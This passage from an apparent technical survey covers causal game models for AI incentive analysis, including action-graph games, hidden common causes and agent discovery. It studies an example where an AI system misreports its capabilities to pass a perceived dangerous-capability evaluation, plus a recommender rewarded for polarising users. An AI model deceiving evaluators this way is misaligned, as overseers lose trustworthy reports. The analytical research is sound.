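A basic action-graph game has no node for temperament. A direct MAID has one for each worker, but each worker's utility table has 2¹⁰¹ entries. If the modeller adds a chain of variables that counts graduates, the MAID needs 100 numbers for temperament, 10,100 for the counts and 40,400 for the utilities, for a total of 50,600. This version still has separate nodes for temperament, education and the number of graduates, so a designer can ask what would happen if someone changed any of them.

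Jiang and colleagues designed temporal action-graph games for such mixtures. Agents act over several time steps, with a running count of how often each action has been chosen. The modeller can add chance variables and specify which counts, chance variables and earlier decisions an agent sees before it acts.

In the main example for temporal action-graph games, 20 cars approach a tollbooth with three lanes in four waves of five. The drivers in each wave see how many cars have already entered each lane, then choose their lanes simultaneously. A driver's payoff falls with the number of other cars that chose the same lane earlier or at the same time. With three lanes, four time steps and at most 20 cars to count, the temporal action-graph game needs at most 3 · 4 · 20 = 240 payoffs, while the size of a direct MAID grows exponentially with the number of cars.

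Every MAID can be written as a temporal action-graph game of about the same size. A temporal action-graph game can be converted into a MAID of polynomial size if the modeller uses counting variables.

Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of computing expected payoffs in tollbooth games with five cars per wave. A standard algorithm on the direct network ran out of memory with more than one wave. The same algorithm with counting variables could handle five waves. Their own algorithm, which also processes the variables in chronological order, could handle at least 20. It took 1,279 seconds to evaluate 100 sets of policies in a game with 14 waves, about as long as the second method needed for five.

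Adding counting variables to a MAID does not by itself make it as fast as a specialised method. But the specialised algorithm also works on a Bayesian network, and Jiang and colleagues explain how to use it within an existing equilibrium algorithm for MAIDs. A MAID can therefore gain this speed and keep the variables and arrows that an incentive analysis needs.

### What a causal reading would require

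Hammond and colleagues note that temporal action-graph games and similar models were mostly designed for efficient computation and do not include rigorous causal reasoning. Calling these models causal would not be enough to give them a causal meaning, because the two networks that Jiang and colleagues use for the same game imply different effects for some interventions.

In the direct network, each count depends on all the decisions made so far, while in the faster one, each count is the previous count plus the latest arrivals. Both give the same probabilities as long as nobody intervenes. Suppose all five cars in the first wave choose lane 1, and someone then sets the lane's count to zero. The next five drivers see an empty lane and choose it. The new count is 10 in the direct network, since it still includes the first wave, but 5 in the faster one.

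The direct network describes a faulty display that hides the first five cars, while the faster network describes a lane that someone has cleared. The designer could mean either, so the modeller has to decide which arrows are causal or use separate variables for the display and the lane. The same question arises for a MAID with counting variables. Some of its counts, such as the number of agents among the first 37 that chose server A, are only steps in a calculation, and it is unclear what intervening on them would mean.

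Otherwise, a causal reading would need the same assumptions as a causal game, and mechanism variables to analyse changes that agents know about in advance.

Under the graphical criteria, a missing path in the converted graph would still rule out an incentive, but the criteria might admit an incentive that no temporal action-graph game with that structure could produce. This is because the completeness proofs assume that each variable can depend on its parents in any way, whereas a counting variable can only add. Hammond and colleagues leave open whether their results on MAIDs carry over to these related models.

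### Building large models from parts

Models of large systems are also easier to handle if modellers can build, test and solve their parts separately. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents a causal framework for this purpose. It extends structural causal influence models, the single-agent version of structural causal games, by allowing explicit constraints on decisions, such as a budget, and open inputs, for which the model specifies neither a probability distribution nor an equation. Modellers can then join two models by using a variable in the first as an open input of the second.

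Their simplest example is a person who divides spending between two periods. In the first period, the person has savings b₁ and income y₁, spends c₁, and keeps a₁ = b₁ + y₁ − c₁. The remainder earns a return R, so the second period starts with b₂ = R · a₁. Because only a₁ links the periods, the modeller can solve the second period for every possible b₂, then use the result to solve the first.

Suppose the person starts with 100 units, has no later income, earns no interest and spends in whole units. Choosing both amounts together means comparing 5,151 pairs. But spending whatever is left is always best in the second period, so only the 101 options for the first period need comparing. The reduction in comparisons is larger in models with many periods. Benthall and Lujan extend the framework to repeated decisions, where the agent may discount the future at a changing rate and the model can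 be used to explain memory.

This kind of modularity would be useful for AI systems with many components. A company could test its model of a training course against data, then connect it to a model of the hiring system without rebuilding either. But Benthall and Lujan's framework covers only one agent, and they leave the extension to several agents for future work.

With several agents, joining the models is easier than solving them in parts. Suppose one component describes the worker, another describes the hiring system, and education links them. The modeller cannot solve either component first, because each side's best decision rule depends on the other's.

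## Objections: hidden causes, shared beliefs and rational agents

The graphical criteria are only as reliable as the graph, and predictions about behaviour also depend on assumptions about what the agents know and how they choose. Critics of causal games have questioned all three, starting with the assumption that nothing outside the graph influences more than one of its variables.

### Hidden common causes

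In Hammond and colleagues' structural causal games, each variable has its own independent noise. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Rationality*, object that real decisions often violate this assumption, because people act on hunches whose causes they cannot name, and those causes may also affect how their choices turn out.

Their main example is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two prisoners stays silent or betrays the other. Each also faces circumstances that neither can observe, such as the judge's mood, and these are favourable with probability 0.4. If the prisoners choose without regard to instinct, their average payoffs are as follows.

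| | Other stays silent | Other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | −1, −1 | −7, −0.5 |
| Betray | −0.5, −7 | −1.9, −1.9 |

Betraying is better whatever the other does, so both betray and get −1.9.

The prisoners also have instincts that depend on their circumstances. In the first world, instinct leads a prisoner to stay silent when circumstances are favourable and to betray when they are not. In the second world, it does the reverse. Each combination of actions and circumstances has the same payoffs in both worlds, so the table is the same. But if both prisoners follow their instincts, each gets 0 in the first world and about −2.4 in the second.

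A prisoner who notices the instinct before acting can also do the opposite. This gives each prisoner four options. In the second world, the prisoner who chooses the row gets these payoffs (the game is symmetric, so the same table works for the other prisoner):

| | Other follows instinct | Other stays silent | Other betrays | Other opposes instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instinct | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
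| Stay silent | −2.6 | −1 | −7 | −5.3 |
| Betray | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Oppose instinct | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other prisoner does, betraying is better than following instinct or staying silent. With those two options removed for both prisoners, opposing instinct is always best, so both oppose it and get 0. The first world has the same table with "follow" and "oppose" swapped, so both prisoners follow their instincts there.

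Maiti and colleagues call such a model a causal normal-form game. They match its three kinds of action to Pearl's three levels: following instinct is association, ignoring it is intervention, and choosing in light of it is counterfactual. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the idea to games with several moves.

They also prove that for any ordinary game, instinctive play can turn out better or worse than equilibrium play without any change to the ordinary payoffs. In the proof, a player also receives a bonus of ½ for matching a hidden coin and a penalty of ½ for failing to match it. A player who ignores instinct matches the coin half the time, so the bonus and penalty average zero. If instinct follows the coin, instinctive play earns an extra ½ per round. Swapping the bonus and the penalty makes it lose ½ instead.

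### Which criticisms apply to causal games

Maiti and Bareinboim call MAIDs "fundamentally associational". This criticism is fair for ordinary MAIDs but does not apply to causal games, which were designed to remove this weakness.

In an appendix to *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti and colleagues argue that Hammond and colleagues' framework leaves out hidden common causes. They also argue that it cannot represent instinctive actions, because a decision has no mechanism until the agent chooses a policy. They add that its procedure for counterfactuals requires the distribution of the noise variables, which nobody can observe. This last point is correct, but it applies to every structural causal model, including their own. The training course example had the same problem, since two different mixtures of people fitted all the experimental data.

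A modeller can answer the other two criticisms by adding two chance variables to the graph, one for the circumstances and one for the instinct. The circumstances have arrows to the payoffs and to the instinct, and the instinct has an arrow to the decision. The prisoner observes the instinct but not the circumstances, and has four deterministic decision rules, which are the four rows of the larger table. An ordinary causal game with independent noise therefore gives the same payoffs and the same equilibrium.

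Maiti and colleagues reject a similar proposal, in which the modeller gives each agent a default action. They argue that the agent doesn't know the function behind its instinct, and that hidden variables would no longer be hidden if the default depended on them. But the modeller can specify this function without the agent knowing it, and the agent needs to observe only the function's output. One of the learning algorithms in *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) takes a very similar approach. It treats each agent's instinct as private information in a Bayesian game, the standard model of players who each know something the others don't. The extra information makes learning slower. It multiplies the paper's bound on the number of training episodes by the square of the number of joint actions, which is a factor of 16 for two agents with two actions each.

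The objection does show that leaving a hidden cause out of the graph is dangerous. If the modeller draws the instinct but not the circumstances, no path connects the instinct to the payoff, so the graphical test implies that observing it has no value. In the second world, however, a prisoner whose partner betrays gets −1.9 without using the instinct and 0 by opposing it, so the observation is worth 1.9.

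The tests for response incentives and value of control share this weakness because they first delete the observations that appear useless. The test for instrumental control incentives is unaffected because it depends only on directed paths from the decision, and a hidden common cause of two other variables does not create such a path.

Hidden causes also distort payoffs estimated from records of past behaviour. In the second world, when both prisoners follow their instincts, those who both betray get 0 on average and those who both stay silent get −1.4. The correct figures for deliberate choices are −1.9 and −1. Maiti and colleagues address this by interrupting the agent just before it acts, recording what it was about to do, and assigning an action at random. With people, it can be hard to say which of several passing intentions counts, and Maiti and colleagues use the last one. This should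 be easier with an AI agent, since a developer can log the action it proposes and execute another.

Being able to override one's instinct can also be a disadvantage. In another of their games, player 1 gets 0 by ignoring instinct, and player 2 does best to follow instinct. If player 1 can oppose instinct and player 2 doesn't know it, player 1 gets 2. If player 2 knows, player 2 stops following instinct and both get −1. The gains and losses are the same as in the earlier bet on a coin, where information helped an agent only if it was secret.

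Maiti and colleagues deal with this by adding a stage at which players choose which kinds of action to allow themselves. In a causal game, the equivalent is a public intervention that removes the arrow from instinct to decision.

### Evidence from sequential games

Maiti and Bareinboim consider tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using this strategy starts by staying silent and then copies the other player's last move. In the first world, an instinctive player betrays 60% of the time, and so does the player copying it. Tit-for-tat then averages 0.6 · (−2.4) + 0.4 · (−5.3) = −3.56 per round, which is worse than the −2.4 from always betraying.

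Another test uses a simple form of poker with three cards, in which a player's body language reveals the right card 80% of the time. A player who uses these signals makes money against one who follows the standard equilibrium. But the two players have different information, and a modeller could represent the same advantage in an ordinary MAID with an arrow from body language to the betting decision.

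Thumm (2026), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, found no such advantage. In these games a leader acts first and a follower responds. The usual solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses the best action given that the follower will respond optimally. Thumm tested 50 randomly generated games and 50 based on five hand-made types meant to favour causal reasoning. Allowing instinctive and counterfactual actions did not raise the players' total payoff in any of them. Leaders chose to follow instinct in 96% of cases, but this led to the same actions as deliberate choice. A simulation of 240 procurement contracts also showed no difference.

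Thumm explains that a rational follower responds to the leader's action, however it came about. Thumm concludes that causal reasoning cannot give an advantage under any equilibrium concept based on best responses, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the leader picks heads or tails and earns 1 for matching a hidden coin, which the leader's instinct always matches. The follower sees the pick and earns 1 for copying it.

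| Leader's choice | Leader's average payoff | Follower's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores instinct | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Follows instinct | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both players are fully rational here, and the game fits Thumm's definitions. By contrast, in the prisoner's dilemma that Thumm describes in detail, the hidden variable affects what the leader is inclined to do but not the payoff of any action. Observing such an instinct has no value, and the graphical test would show this. If the other test games share this feature, we should expect to find no improvement.

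### Agents with different models of the game

To predict that agents will play a Nash equilibrium, game theorists usually assume that all the agents know the game, know that the others know it, and so on. This assumption can fail when an AI system is wrong about what its evaluators can see, or when the evaluators are wrong about what the system believes.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) represents such beliefs with a network in which each node is a MAID. Each of these MAIDs, or blocks, is one way of thinking about the situation. Additional variables give the probability one agent assigns to another agent using a particular block to make a decision.

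Their example involves two baseball managers. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, and Bob can order a pitch-out, a throw that makes stealing harder. When Alice's team is ahead, she gets these average payoffs, and Bob gets the negative of each.

| | Bob orders a pitch-out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice orders a steal | −26 | −4 |
| Alice does not | 10 | 0 |

Alice does better not to steal whatever Bob does, so Bob has no reason to order a pitch-out. Now suppose experts have publicly recommended both a steal and a pitch-out, and each manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will obey. Bob then expects a pitch-out to give Alice 0.7 · (−26) + 0.3 · 10 = −15.2, compared with 0.7 · (−4) = −2.8 without one. Bob orders the pitch-out, Alice doesn't steal, and Bob loses 10. (Gal and Pfeffer report a solution in which Alice sometimes steals, but it does not follow from their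 printed payoffs.)

The network has three blocks: the game itself, one in which Alice obeys the experts, and one in which Bob does. A modeller can convert any such network into a single MAID, which existing algorithms can solve. The MAID contains at most one copy of each block for each agent, so with three blocks and two agents it is at most six times as large as one block. But the modeller has to describe every mental model and say how likely each agent thinks it is, and the combined MAID is hard to read, even in the baseball example. Still, a rock-paper-scissors program based on this approach beat the top entries from a programming competition.

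Foxabbott and colleagues note that these networks still require a common prior, meaning all the agents' beliefs must derive from one initial probability distribution. Their incomplete-information MAIDs drop this requirement. Each possible game specifies every agent's beliefs about which game they are in, and those games in turn specify further beliefs.

In the main example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The human can see the system's true capabilities, so honesty would always lead to deployment.

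The system, however, believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It thinks the human sees only its report, and gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects to be deployed every time. In fact, the human deploys it only when the report is true.

| | System's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
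| What the system expects | 1 | 0.4 |
| What happens | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| If the system were honest | 1 | 1 |

The human is certain of one game, and the system is certain of another. Neither has seen evidence that would rule out the other's game, so no common prior fits their beliefs.

Nash equilibrium is also a poor guide to behaviour here. It requires the human to respond optimally in the game the human believes in, but allows the human any behaviour in the game that exists only in the system's beliefs. The system might therefore expect the human to act at random, even though it believes the human is rational.

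Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit how many levels of belief the agents have and work upwards from the lowest. In the example, the system thinks that the human expects honest reports. Such a human would deploy the system after a report of low capabilities, so the system always makes that report. The real human anticipates this and deploys the system only when the report is true. This gives the result in the table, but the result depends on the modeller's assumption about the lowest level of belief, which may be hard to check.

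Incentive analysis also becomes more complicated, because an incomplete-information MAID has no single graph to which the criteria apply. The modeller can still apply them to each agent's version of the game. The graph that the system believes is correct helps to predict what it will try to do, and the true graph shows what it could gain.

### Agents without a known goal

The definitions of incentives assume an agent that maximises a known utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that one cannot measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or its internal states.

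Suppose that in the hiring game nobody attends university and the system hires everyone. The system might be maximising the firm's payoff, maximising the number of people hired, or following a fixed instruction to hire every applicant. Its behaviour would reveal which only if something changed. For example, if it could see the results of a personality test, a system maximising the firm's payoff would start to reject lazy applicants, while the other two would still hire everyone.

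This objection is stronger against claims about a system's goals than against claims about what its training rewards. A developer who wrote the training objective can use the graph to find out whether that objective rewards influencing users' opinions, without determining the trained system's goal. But the system may have learned to pursue something else, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Analysing the objective then does little to predict what the system will do in new conditions.

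Another response is to replace best responses with a rationality relation that describes imperfect agents. Some graphical results still hold. Suppose a system chooses better options more often but not always the best one, with probabilities that depend only on the differences in expected payoff. If the graph rules out value of information for an observation, that observation doesn't affect those differences, so the system still ignores it. For example, if a personality test revealed temperament, the system would treat graduates and non-graduates alike.

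Ruling out an incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour, because a system may act from habit. A system trained before the firm introduced the test might go on favouring graduates, although education no longer gives it useful information.

Gal and Pfeffer represent such agents by distinguishing an agent's best response from the strategy it actually plays. Suppose the hiring system plays its best response 70% of the time and otherwise follows an old rule that hires only graduates. Non-graduates then get the job at most 70% of the time. The equilibrium in which half of the hard-working people attend university disappears, because it requires the system to hire 80% of non-graduates. There are still equilibria in which everyone attends and others in which nobody does, but the worker now averages 3.5 in all of them, a loss of 1.5 in those where nobody attends. The modeller can therefore calculate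 how much the system's lapses affect even rational workers, but has to get the 30% from data because the graph doesn't include it.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They tested the abilities separately on subtasks, then compared the results with performance on whole tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most of the models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. A diagram that assumed optimal choice would have overestimated these models' performance. The results are for models available in early 2025, and more recent ones may behave differently.

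Thumm goes further, arguing that the assumption of rational best responses fails for AI agents because a language model's learned tendencies and reasoning don't correspond neatly to rational choice. But Thumm's experiments did not include language models, and Thumm leaves to future work a comparison of models told to follow their instincts with models told to choose optimally.

### Finding the agents and the arrows

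Modellers usually draw the graph from their own understanding of the situation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) propose finding the agents by experiment instead. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A trained hiring system and a fixed rule that hires only graduates make the same decisions if only hard-working people attend university. If only lazy people attend instead, and the system can retrain, it switches to hiring non-graduates, while the fixed rule still hires only graduates. So in the graph with mechanism variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the worker's decision rule to the trained system's rule, but not to the fixed one.

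A further experiment distinguishes an agent's goal from the means it uses to reach it. In the recommender example, posts change users' opinions, which affect clicks.

1. Change how opinions respond to posts. The recommender adapts, because opinions affect clicks.
2. Make clicks independent of opinions and repeat the change. The recommender no longer adapts, so opinions were only a means to something else.
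3. Change how posts lead to clicks. The recommender adapts even if clicks have no further effects, so the experimenter marks clicks as its utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such experiments recover the correct diagram. The experiments can be expensive, because the developer may have to retrain the system after each change. With five variables, as in the job market, there are 20 ordered pairs of mechanisms to test. The experimenter must also choose the variables in advance, and a poor choice can lead them to miss an agent or mistake two agents for one.

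Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The proof reconstructs that model from the agent's choices under different changes, so a developer could in principle learn some of the arrows in the causal graph by studying a capable agent. But this works only if the agent chooses almost optimally, which is one of the disputed assumptions.

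If the graph is missing an arrow, a dangerous incentive can look impossible. Suppose a designer rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinion, but a bug makes a fraction w of predictions use the opinion after it has changed. As before, a neutral post scores 5. A polarising post now scores an average of 4(1 − w) + 8w = 4 + 4w. The designer's graph has no path from the changed opinion to the reward, so it rules out an instrumental control incentive. But the incentive exists for any w above zero, and the system shows polarising posts once w exceeds one quarter.

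An extra arrow into a chance or utility variable is less dangerous, because it may only lead the designer to investigate an incentive that doesn't exist. But an extra arrow into a decision can hide a real incentive. If the modeller wrongly believes that the hiring system observes temperament, the graphical test rules out any value in observing education. When only hard-working people attend university, education is in fact worth 1 to a system that cannot observe temperament. A designer should therefore check what the system actually observes before relying on such a result.
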